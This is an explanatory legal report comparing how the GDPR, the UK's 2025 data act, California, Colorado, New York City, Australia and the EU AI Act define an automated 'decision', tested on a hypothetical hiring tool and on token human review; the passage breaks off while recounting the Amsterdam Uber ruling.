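# Gaps between legal definitions of an AI decision

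## How a law decides that an AI output is a decision

Many laws on automated systems protect people only when there has been a "decision". If software refuses someone a loan or a job interview, or plays a large enough part in the refusal, that person may gain a right to know about it, to hear the reasons and to have a human review it. Each law's "decision definition" determines whether a system's output, or someone's use of it, counts as a regulated decision. These definitions differ, so the same score can be a regulated decision under one law but not under another.

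Legislators need to distinguish decisions from other outputs because software produces outputs constantly, and some, such as a spam filter's, don't warrant a right of appeal. The idea predates modern AI. In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), keeps the rule in Article 22. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) traces the rule to a fear that full automation harms human dignity and lets the people in charge abdicate responsibility.

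Whether an output counts as a decision affects what an organisation may do and what rights a person has. Under Article 22, an organisation may not take a solely automated decision with serious effects unless a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can generally demand human intervention, put their own view and contest the result, and the organisation must disclose beforehand that it automates such decisions and the logic it uses. The UK loosened its version in 2025, and most solely automated decisions there are now lawful by default, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), but the organisation must give the person information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 resembles product-safety law in that most of its duties (testing, documentation,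 registration, reporting of risks) fall on the company that builds a "high-risk" system, though people also get a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system to decide about them.

Laws often do not define the word "decision." Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, point out that the GDPR does not define it and that EU law has no general meaning of the word to fall back on. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, an American federal bill that did not pass, did not define it either. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of legal AI definitions, see a problem with leaving the word undefined, because one lawyer could argue that a decision is a psychological process and another that it is an outcome with consequences. On the first reading, a machine might never make a decision.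 Whether an AI output counts as a decision therefore depends mostly on the words around "decision" in the law.

### Five tests

The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave split Article 22 into four conditions, which *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) restates. There must be (1) a decision that is based (2) solely on (3) automated data processing and (4) has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Comparing several laws requires a slightly different set of five tests: the kind of system, the kind of output, how large a part humans play, how serious the effect is, and whose act it is.

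**Kind of system.** The GDPR's rule applies to any technology, provided the processing involves personal data. The AI Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI. Mireille Hildebrandt, discussing work by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale in the review journal Jotwell, warned that a law limited to AI can miss decision-support programs that follow fixed rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, argues in *What's in a Name?* that being simple does not make a system less capable of harm or error. That seems right, since a spreadsheet formula can cut off someone's benefit just as a neural network can.

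**Kind of output.** Software may produce a score, a ranking, a recommendation, a piece of text or an action such as a payment. Davis and Schwemer describe a process in which a program analyses data, the program issues a ranking or score, and a person makes the final choice. They treat each of these three steps as a possible "decision". Under a law that recognises only the last step, the decision-maker will often be a person.

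Laws differ in how much human involvement they allow before an AI output no longer counts as a decision. The narrowest apply only if no person played a meaningful part. Others apply if the output materially influenced the result, and the broadest cover any system that "facilitates" human decision-making.

**Seriousness of the effect.** Article 22 of the GDPR requires a legal effect, such as a refusal of citizenship, or a similarly significant effect, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Laws also differ on whether favorable effects count. Palmiotto notes that the EU's parallel rule for law enforcement bodies refers to "adverse" legal effects while Article 22 does not, so an automated approval can fall under the GDPR.

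When a credit agency computes a score and a bank refuses the loan, it may be unclear which of them made the decision. A law that binds only the deployer, the organisation using a system, may not reach the developer that built it, and the reverse also happens. Some laws narrow the class of actors further. The 2022 American bill, for example, covered only organisations above certain thresholds of revenue or data processing.

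A law covers an output only if the output passes all five tests, so an organisation that wants to avoid the law can focus on whichever test is easiest to fail. The 2019 version of the American bill covered systems that make a decision or facilitate a human one, but Adams and colleagues still thought companies could avoid it very easily by describing their processes as less automated than they were.

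The tests are separate, as a Dutch court showed in its ruling on SyRI, a government system that produced risk reports on possible welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that submitting a risk report had a significant effect on the person, though not a legal one. It declined to rule on whether the report met the GDPR's exact definition of an automated decision, but still considered the effect when it assessed the scheme under the human right to private life.

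### Two hundred applicants

Suppose an employer has 200 applicants for a job. A tool bought from a software company ranks them all. A recruiter interviews the top ten and rejects the rest.

Arrangements like this are common. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the usual sequence in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications and may score, rank or filter the applications. Applicants who score well may go on to an interview, and those below a threshold may be rejected before a recruiter can review their application. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), but those employers volunteered, so they may not be typical.

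The ranking might come from a machine-learning model or from a script that counts keywords. The applicants could not tell the difference, but under the first test, a law that covers only AI might apply to one and not the other.

The output is an ordered list that doesn't include the word "reject". The employer can fairly point out that the tool would have produced the same list if the recruiter had planned to interview fifty people. For the applicant in 143rd place, this is not much of an answer, because the list and the cut-off together determined the outcome.

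The human share is awkward because it differs from applicant to applicant. The recruiter meets ten people, reads their applications and forms a view of each, but may not have opened the applications of the other 190, who make up 95% of the field. The recruiter decided how many people to meet, but that involved no judgment of any particular applicant. The first complication Binns and Veale list in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) is that a process can have adequate human input overall and still be fully automated for a subset of the people in it. An auditor who checks the recruiter's interviews would see careful human work and could easily miss that subset.

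Losing a chance at a job is a serious effect by most standards, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. But many of the 190 would have failed in any fair process, so a law that counts only effects that occurred would protect fewer of them than a law that also counts possible effects.

The parties can dispute whose act the rejections were, because the software company designed the ranking, the employer bought it and the recruiter sent the rejections. The company can argue that it only supplied a list, and the employer can argue that a human did the hiring.

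### Most systems divide a decision up

The hiring tool is hard to classify because it takes over part of a decision and leaves the rest to a person. Palmiotto's study suggests that this is normal. It opens with a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers scrutinised the riskier groups more closely. When two organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

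Palmiotto used Derya Ozkul's survey of technology in European migration and asylum systems, which drew on freedom of information requests, interviews and parliamentary questions. The fully automated decisions were approvals. Norway, for example, automatically approves some residence and citizenship applications and sends the others to a caseworker. In the other cases people stayed involved, and Palmiotto sorts the software's role into three further categories.

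*Automated triage* assigns or sorts cases. The UK used it after Brexit to route applications from EU residents to caseworkers with suitable skills. More than 7.2 million of these applications had arrived by March 2023. *Automated suspicion* flags someone for investigation. A Home Office tool in use since 2019 rates couples who plan to marry as green or red, and a red rating has led to interviews, home visits and delays of up to seventy days. *Automated evidence* helps to prove a fact. Canadian officials withdrew refugee status from two sisters mainly because of a photo comparison by facial recognition software. A court later found the decision unreasonable.

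None of the three normally counts as a solely automated decision under the GDPR, because an official takes the formal step. The categories also overlap. The marriage tool's rating stays on file, and a caseworker can consult it years later when one of the couple applies for permanent residence. Palmiotto therefore classifies by use, asking in turn whether the outcome is a decision, what part the human plays in it, what the human does with the system's output, and which fundamental rights are at stake. Existing definitions tend to skip the third question.

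The evidence that legal categories miss most real systems is limited. It comes from one part of the public sector, where secrecy restricted what Ozkul could discover, and it describes the tools found without measuring their share of all decisions. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes more generally that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so appears to escape Article 22, but it gives no count either. In Palmiotto's terms, the hiring tool looks like triage for the ten people who get interviews, but much more like a solely automated decision for the other 190, because ordinary triage sends every case to a person.

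### When two laws meet the same output

Two laws that define a decision differently sometimes both apply to the same AI output. If a machine-learning tool rejects job applicants with nobody involved, the employer has to comply with both Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act, which lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

Often only one of the two laws, GDPR Article 22 or the AI Act, applies to a system. A program that follows fixed rules and rejects people automatically can fall under Article 22 but outside the AI Act's definition of AI. Cases where only the AI Act applies are probably more common. Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, written in 2022 about the draft Act, notes that the draft's high-risk duties could apply even where a human makes the final decision based on the system's recommendation. The final text added an exception for some systems that do not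 materially influence the outcome.

An output can fall outside both the category of solely automated decisions and the AI Act's high-risk list. Palmiotto's example is triage software that only assigns files to caseworkers.

A case falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR when a competent person reviews the output and can overrule it. The AI Act requires that such a person be able to oversee a high-risk system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the two laws call for different roles, so one employee may not serve both purposes. On its natural reading, Article 22 requires a "gate", a person whose contribution is needed for any decision to be made, while the AI Act requires a "switch", someone outside the process who watches it and can step in. An employee who clicks "approve" on every rejection without thinking is a gate but does not oversee the system. If a supervisor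 could intervene but rarely does, most decisions remain automated, so Article 22 may still apply to them. The Future of Privacy Forum reached the compatible conclusion that building in tools for human oversight does not by itself take a system outside Article 22.

### Gaps and chosen exclusions

Some differences in scope are harmless because they remove no protection that people had reason to want. California's rules leave out firewalls, calculators and spellcheckers so long as these do not replace human decision-making. The 2022 American bill excluded "passive computing infrastructure", meaning technology such as web hosting that does not influence the outcome of a decision. Wide definitions also have drawbacks, and industry groups complained that California's draft could cover too many business decisions.

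A gap exists when an output affects someone but a protection is missing because the output falls outside one law's definition, or every law's. A case can be a gap even if legislators meant to leave it out. The EU chose the word "solely" on purpose, but *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) observes that many discrimination risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. Excluding partly automated decisions may make sense if the aim is to stop machines from making decisions about people unsupervised, but may still leave a gap if the aim is to stop biased scores from depriving people of jobs.

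People disagree about whether triage is a decision. The European Commission considered automated case assignment low risk, reasoning that an official who received an unsuitable file would pass it on. Palmiotto responds with the example of a hospital emergency room, where a patient given a green code instead of a red one may be seriously harmed before any doctor makes a mistake. The Commission's argument holds when sorting changes only who reads the file, but not when it also changes how closely the official examines it, as with the visa tool.

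Other laws may still protect people when Article 22 does not apply. An organisation outside Article 22 must still follow general data protection principles and have a lawful basis for using the data, as the ICO reminds British firms in *What if Article 22 doesn't apply to our processing?* The EU's Court of Justice has gone further in cases on the screening of air passengers, requiring reliable, non-discriminatory criteria and individual human review before any adverse measure. It derived these requirements from fundamental rights without first asking whether the screening was an "automated decision". But those cases concerned state security powers, and a rejected applicant would struggle to use them against a private employer. Leaving the ranking outside the definition would not harm the 190 applicants if somebody had read their applications anyway, or if another law gave them the notice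 and review they missed.

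## One hiring tool under several laws

The hiring example is useful for comparing laws. In it, a recruiter interviews the software's top ten applicants and rejects the other 190 without opening their files. If the software learned to rank from data, the employer is big enough for every law to bind it, and the job comes with an ordinary employment contract, nine sets of rules in the EU, the UK, the US and Australia might apply. Three apply only if people played too small a part. Whether the other six apply depends mainly on what the ranking was for or what it contributed.

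### Rules that apply when a person is missing

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects. The employer would argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a person saw the list and sent the rejections, and this might succeed if a court looked at the hiring round as a whole. The applicant in 143rd place seems to have the better argument, because nobody considered anything about them except their rank.

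The UK replaced its copy of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever judges this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ranking job applicants is profiling, so this wording helps the 190. It helps them less than EU law would, because a British employer needs no special justification for a solely automated rejection unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

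California's privacy rules define automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Substantial replacement means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter may have had the knowledge and authority but analysed nothing else about the 190, so the rules probably cover those rejections. Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*.

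Applicants covered by the Californian rules can expect a notice before the employer uses the tool and, on request, an explanation afterwards. They can also opt out, but an exception for hiring lets the employer refuse if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

### Rules that depend on the ranking

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's AI Act of 2024, covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. It applies when an employer uses ADMT to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about access to a job. Colorado defines ADMT much more broadly than California does, including technology whose output merely guides or assists a decision. To count as a material influence, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including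 by constraining, ranking, scoring" or recommending.

A ranking that keeps 190 people from an interview meets both parts. The employer's best defence is probably an exclusion for tools that an individual uses solely to "summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, since sorting 200 applications is, in a sense, organising them. But a parallel exclusion elsewhere in the act does not cover systems whose rankings materially influence the outcome, and it would be odd if employers could avoid that limit by relying on this one.

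Within 30 days, rejected applicants in Colorado get a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's role in it. They can ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate data and for a human to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Some applicants would get none of this, because the act covers only jobs that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, which seems to leave out independent contractors. The act also excludes fraud prevention and identity checks, so if an identity check wrongly flagged a real applicant as fake, the employer could argue that the act did not apply.

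New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules limit this phrase to cases where the employer relies solely on the tool's score or ranking, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer relied solely on the ranking for the 190 applicants, so it needs an independent bias audit from within the past year, must publish a summary of it, and must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. These requirements do not give rejected applicants a right to reasons.

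In Australia, a duty that begins on 10 December 2026 covers computer programs that make a decision or do something "substantially and directly related to making" one, if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The ranking probably qualifies. But the employer only has to describe, in its general privacy policy, the kinds of decision involved and the kinds of personal information the program uses, so Applicant 143 would learn nothing about their own case.

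California's Civil Rights Council has rules, in force since October 2025, for any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, such as hiring. The rules confirm that an employer can be liable for a tool that discriminates on a protected ground such as race, sex or disability, and they require employers to keep the tool's data for four years.

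The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so the recruiter's behaviour matters much less. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which covers software that learned to rank from data. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended for recruitment, in particular to "analyse and filter job applications". The developer of such a system has to test and document it, and the employer has to tell applicants about its use. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that the deployer, here the employer, takes "on the basis of the output". The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

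The EU's Platform Work Directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting people who work through digital labour platforms, including decisions about recruitment. That phrase is one of the broadest in these laws, but the directive regulates one of the narrowest groups of companies and doesn't apply to an ordinary employer. If the 200 people were couriers applying to a delivery app, the app would have to tell them about the automated systems it used to select them. Once they were working, only a human could suspend or close their accounts. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

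The results for one of the 190 are as follows.

| Law | Threshold phrase | Human share required | Effect required | In or out | Protection gained or lost | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | No meaningful human part | Legal or similarly significant | Probably in | Gains a limit on such decisions, human intervention and a right to contest | 25 May 2018 |
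| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "no meaningful human involvement" | No meaningful human part | Legal or similarly significant | Probably in | Gains the safeguards, but the decision is lawful by default | 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | "replace" or "substantially replace" | No informed reviewer with authority | Gives or denies a job, housing, credit or the like | Probably in | Gains notice and explanation; may lose the opt-out | 1 January 2027 |
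| California civil rights rules | "makes a decision or facilitates" one | Any | Concerns an employment benefit | In | Gains a discrimination claim and preserved records, but no notice | 1 October 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Any | Bears on access to a job; rejection for the right to review | In | Gains notice, explanation, correction and some human review | 1 January 2027 |
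| New York City Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | Ranking is the only or weightiest factor, or overrules others | Screens for a job or promotion | In | Gains a bias audit and notice, but no reasons | 5 July 2023 |
| Australian transparency duty | "substantially and directly related" | Any | Could significantly affect rights or interests | Probably in | Gains a general description in a privacy policy | 10 December 2026 |
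| EU AI Act | Recruitment use (Annex III); "on the basis of the output" (Article 86) | Any | For an explanation, a significant effect the person sees as harmful | In | Gains testing, notice and explanation | 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | "take or support" | Any | Significantly affects platform workers | Out | Loses information about the tool | National laws due 2 December 2026 |

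Only the platform directive clearly excludes the ordinary employer, so the original facts produce fewer gaps than one might expect. But the protections are very uneven. On 5 December 2026, an applicant could rely only on the GDPR, the UK act, the Californian civil rights rules and New York's law, because the others did not yet apply or did not cover the employer.

### Changing one fact at a time

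Three changes to the story show how sensitive the results are. In the first, the employer removes the recruiter, and the software sends the rejections itself. In the second, the recruiter reads all 200 files alongside the ranking and has the authority to ignore it. In the third, instead of running the software, the employer sends the applications to a vendor, which runs its own system and sells back an ordered list. The next table omits the platform directive because none of these changes would make the employer a platform.

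| Law | No recruiter | Recruiter reads every file | Vendor sells only the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Clearly in | Out | Vendor may be a decision-maker too |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Clearly in | Out | No clear change |
| California privacy rules | Clearly in | Out | No change |
| California civil rights rules | No change | No change | Vendor may be liable as the employer's agent |
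| Colorado SB 26-189 | No change | In, unless the ranking had a trivial part or no effect | Unclear who the deployer is |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No change | Out, unless the ranking outweighs or overrules other factors | No change |
| Australian transparency duty | Policy must list the decision as fully automated | Probably no change | No change |
| EU AI Act | No change | No change | Vendor may be the deployer, so the right to an explanation is doubtful |

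Removing the recruiter changes little for the applicant, who was already in this position in practice. It mostly takes an argument away from the employer. In the EU, it also makes it hard to avoid asking whether the employer may lawfully reject people this way at all.

The case of the careful recruiter matters more. Applicants lose protection under the GDPR, the UK act and California's privacy rules, and possibly in New York. In return, a person considers them, which may be a fair exchange if the recruiter's judgment is independent of the ranking. If the ranking influences how the recruiter reads each file, applicant 143 may be rejected for the same reason as before and no longer have a right to be told about the tool. New York's rule is the hardest to apply here because someone has to determine how much weight the ranking carried, and a recruiter who forms an overall impression may not know.

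The vendor's involvement makes it unclear whose decision it is. The EU's Court of Justice has treated a credit agency's score as a decision in its own right where the lender draws strongly on it, and a vendor of rankings could be in the same position. Under the AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses a system "under its authority", which describes the vendor better than the employer. Yet Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where the deployer takes the decision. The employer could therefore argue that it was not the deployer, and the vendor that it did not take the decision, so that neither would owe an explanation. A court might well reject these arguments because they would defeat the purpose of the right, but the wording permits them. Colorado's act raises a similar problem because it requires the deployer to give the notices but defines a deployer as a business that "deploys" the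 technology, without defining that verb.

Coverage also depends on the kind of software. A script that counts keywords is probably outside both New York's law and the AI Act, but the ADMT rules in California and Colorado can still cover it.

A recruiter might also paste the applications into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it for a ranking. Colorado excludes some chatbots from its definition of ADMT if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. This recruiter intends that use, so the exclusion should not apply and the employer should have to give the usual notices. The chatbot's developer probably has no duties here, because its duties cover only uses for which it marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the product. The employer then has to explain the role of a system that the developer never had to document for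 hiring. In the EU, an employer that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can become its "provider" and take on the developer's duties.

### Two definitions in California

Two sets of rules in the same state can classify one tool differently. The careful recruiter in Los Angeles reads every file alongside the tool's ranking. Because the tool does not replace or substantially replace human decision-making, it is not ADMT under California's privacy rules, and the employer need not give notice, explain the output or consider an opt-out. But it is an automated decision system under the state's civil rights rules because it "facilitates" a human decision, so the employer must keep its data for four years.

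An applicant who suspects discrimination can therefore sue, and the evidence should still exist. But the civil rights rules do not require the employer to tell applicants that it used a tool, and the privacy rules that would have required this no longer apply. An applicant who believes that a recruiter preferred other candidates has little reason to ask for the ranking data.

Each set of rules makes sense for its own purpose. The privacy rules give people some control when a machine takes over a decision, while the civil rights rules aim to prevent discrimination, which can happen whether or not a person takes part in the decision. But an anti-discrimination right depends partly on notice, and California put the notice requirement in the privacy rules, which have the narrower definition.

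The civil rights rules also generally cover employers with five or more employees, while the privacy rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data handling. A firm of twenty people below those thresholds could use software to reject every applicant automatically without owing them notice under the privacy rules.

### Two definitions in Colorado

Colorado's privacy rules, which have applied since July 2023, divide automation into three tiers. Processing is *solely automated* if no human reviews it or intervenes. It is *human reviewed* if someone looks at it without giving it meaningful consideration, and *human involved* if someone meaningfully considers the data or the output and has authority to change the result. People can opt out of profiling for certain important decisions in the solely automated and human reviewed tiers, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed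 and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In the human involved tier, the organisation may refuse an opt-out request if it gives the person certain information about the decision.

The privacy rules list employment among the important decisions, but the privacy statute behind them excludes job applicants from its definition of "consumer". None of the 200 applicants can therefore opt out, whatever the tool's tier, even if no human is involved. The new act does count job applicants who live in Colorado as consumers, but it contains no opt-out. The legislators evidently noticed the mismatch, because they lifted the exclusion for the right to correct inaccurate data but left it in place for the opt-out.

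The same tiers would apply to a large landlord whose software ranks 200 people applying for flats. If the software rejects people by itself, or an employee approves its list without thinking, applicants can opt out under the privacy rules. They also get the new act's notices and, if rejected, a chance of human review. If an employee properly considers each application, the landlord may refuse an opt-out, but the new act still applies as long as the ranking was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

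The new act partly fills a gap in the privacy rules for the landlord's applicants, since it protects people whose cases a human considered with the software's help. However, human review, unlike an opt-out, is available only after an adverse decision, which may be too late if someone else has already taken the flat. The new act also does not cover some tools, such as one that summarises each application without scoring or ranking anybody.

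A landlord subject to both laws has to work out how they fit together. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the new act refers to the privacy statute in several places but does not address how it interacts with these tiers. The firm hopes the attorney general will clarify this through rules. It also warned in May 2026 that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the act.

### The EU's changing timetable

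In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two "omnibus" bills to simplify EU digital law. One would amend the AI Act, whose high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted to delay these rules until technical standards and other support were ready. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a report from the British Society for Computers and Law, gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027. The Parliament approved the deal in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, planned to approve it on 29 June.

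The 190 will therefore go sixteen more months without the AI Act's recruitment protections. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the high-risk rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so applicants probably cannot use it any sooner.

The other bill, on data and privacy, would change Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the Commission for wanting to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. The Commission proposed to rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It also wanted to make the contract exception easier to use by stating that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

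Governments resisted the rewrite, and the Council's first compromise text dropped the change to Article 22, as the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) reported in *The Digital Omnibus*. Part of the change soon returned in a version described in an April explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). That version keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions but adopts the Commission's reading of "necessary". The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), has the same reading in its preamble and adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated options should use the least intrusive one.

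None of these versions removes the word "solely", so the employer with the careful recruiter would still fall outside Article 22. The change would matter most if there were no recruiter. In guidelines they endorsed in 2018, EU data protection authorities interpreted "necessary" narrowly but accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift them. Automation is harder to justify for two hundred applications, since a recruiter could read them in a few days. Under the June draft, that fact would no longer defeat the employer's case, but the employer would still have to show that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract and provide human intervention on request.

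The bill has moved slowly since the summer. The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, published the next day, covers the position's treatment of personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so the June draft remains the best guide to what governments want on that article. The Parliament has not yet settled its own position. Its members tabled many amendments, and the privacy group noyb analysed over 1,000 of them for its *Ranking*. In December the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. EU leaders had wanted a final agreement by the end of 2026. The Parliament and the Council cannot start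 negotiating until the Parliament has a position, and the existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

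## When a person's approval takes a system outside the law

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only "solely" automated decisions, so an organisation can try to avoid it by adding a person. For example, software lists job applicants to reject, and an employee approves the list. The employer then treats the rejections as human decisions supported by software, and on that view Article 22 does not apply. The applicants lose the article's safeguards, although the software, the list and the rejections are the same as they would be without the employee's approval.

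Whether the employer is right depends on what the employee did between receiving the list and approving it. The employer judges this first, usually in private. No regulator has to agree in advance, and a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. Approval without real review can therefore deny people their rights for years, until one of them sues or a regulator investigates.

Many employers already have someone who could give this approval. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. That figure doesn't measure how closely the reviewers look.

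### An exit in one law and a duty in another

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person oversees it. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, explain that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which adding a reviewer does not change.

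The timing of classification supports the same conclusion. A developer has to classify a system before putting it on the market, so the classification could hardly depend on how carefully a recruiter reviews its output a year later.

Human involvement still plays one small role in classification. Article 6(3) contains a "filter" that lets a developer exempt a system on the high-risk list if its job is limited enough, for instance because it only prepares material for an assessment or improves work a person has already finished. The developer can cite the human's part as evidence that the system's job is limited, but the European Commission rules out exempting a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

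*EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, gives examples from the draft. A system that sorts documents into set categories can pass the filter, but one that ranks them or labels them "useful" for a human assessor cannot. Nor can any system that profiles people. The hiring tool profiles applicants, so it would stay high-risk even if the recruiter read all 200 files. The draft is not binding and the Commission may still change it, though Freshfields expects it to influence what companies and regulators do.

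An employer subject to both laws has mixed incentives. It can avoid duties under Article 22 by showing that its reviewer matters, but the AI Act requires it to provide oversight and gives no exemption for doing so. The training records and job descriptions that show proper oversight under the AI Act are also what an employer would produce in court to argue that its decisions fall outside Article 22. Complying well with the AI Act can therefore deprive applicants of their rights under Article 22. This works only if the overseer takes part in each decision since, as Baum and Laux argue, decisions are still automated if someone merely watches the process.

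Exempting systems when a person reviews their decisions gives employers a reason to pay for a competent reviewer. Real review is expensive, and an employer that gets nothing in return may prefer to automate fully and accept the extra duties. But a cheap, superficial review qualifies for the same exemption until someone exposes it. Under the AI Act, neither kind of review reduces an employer's duties, so the quality of oversight depends heavily on enforcement.

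### Four tests of real review

Regulators expected organisations to try token human approval. The guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require a person's part in the decision to be more than symbolic, and that person must have the authority and competence to change the result (summarised in Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Under the same guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision (quoted on Leiden University's Zwenneblog, 2022).

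The UK ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the 2025 act, has a similar test. Reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, be able to go against it, and consider the available input data and other factors. If they routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

California's privacy rules require an informed reviewer who does some real analysis and has authority over the result. According to the National Law Review's *California Finalizes Groundbreaking Regulations on AI, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity* (2025), this work will probably fall to fairly senior people, such as upper management. A business whose reviewer falls short must describe that person's role in the notice it gives people before using the tool. This disclosure depends on the business being honest about the reviewer's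 role.

The Colorado General Assembly wrote the most detailed of the four tests. Its "meaningful human review" requires a trained person who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision, considers the available relevant primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

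| Test | Authority | Knowledge | Material to consider | Deference | Effect of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Can change the decision | Competent to change it | All relevant data | Review must be more than symbolic | Article 22 does not apply |
| UK guidance | Can go against the output | Competent to interpret it | Input data and other factors | No routine agreement without real assessment | Safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply |
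| California privacy rules | Can make or change the decision | Can interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | No separate rule | The tool is not ADMT |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Can approve, modify or override | Training, plus information about the output | Relevant, available primary evidence | Must not default to the output | The person gets the promised review, and the act still applies |

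The wording could matter if a second AI tool summarises each application and the recruiter reads only the ranking and the summary. A Californian employer could argue that the summary is "other relevant information". That argument would be weaker in Colorado, where an application is primary evidence but a summary of it probably is not.

Colorado's test is the strictest. It describes the review that a rejected person can ask for afterwards, and it is the only test that does not decide whether the law applies. A Colorado employer that carries out a perfect review must still give the act's notices if the software materially influenced the decision. It therefore has less reason to fake a review than an employer in the EU, though it may be tempted to claim that a review would not be commercially reasonable.

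All four tests describe the reviewer and the procedure, but none sets a minimum for how many of the software's mistakes the reviewer must catch.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One of the Uber cases is the best-known European judgment on token human review. In that case, Uber had messaged four drivers to say that it had closed their accounts for fraud and would not reopen them.

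*Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out Uber's defence. Uber argued that software applying dozens of rules had flagged possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. As described, this process appears to meet all the requirements of the European guidelines, and the court of first instance had accepted the defence.

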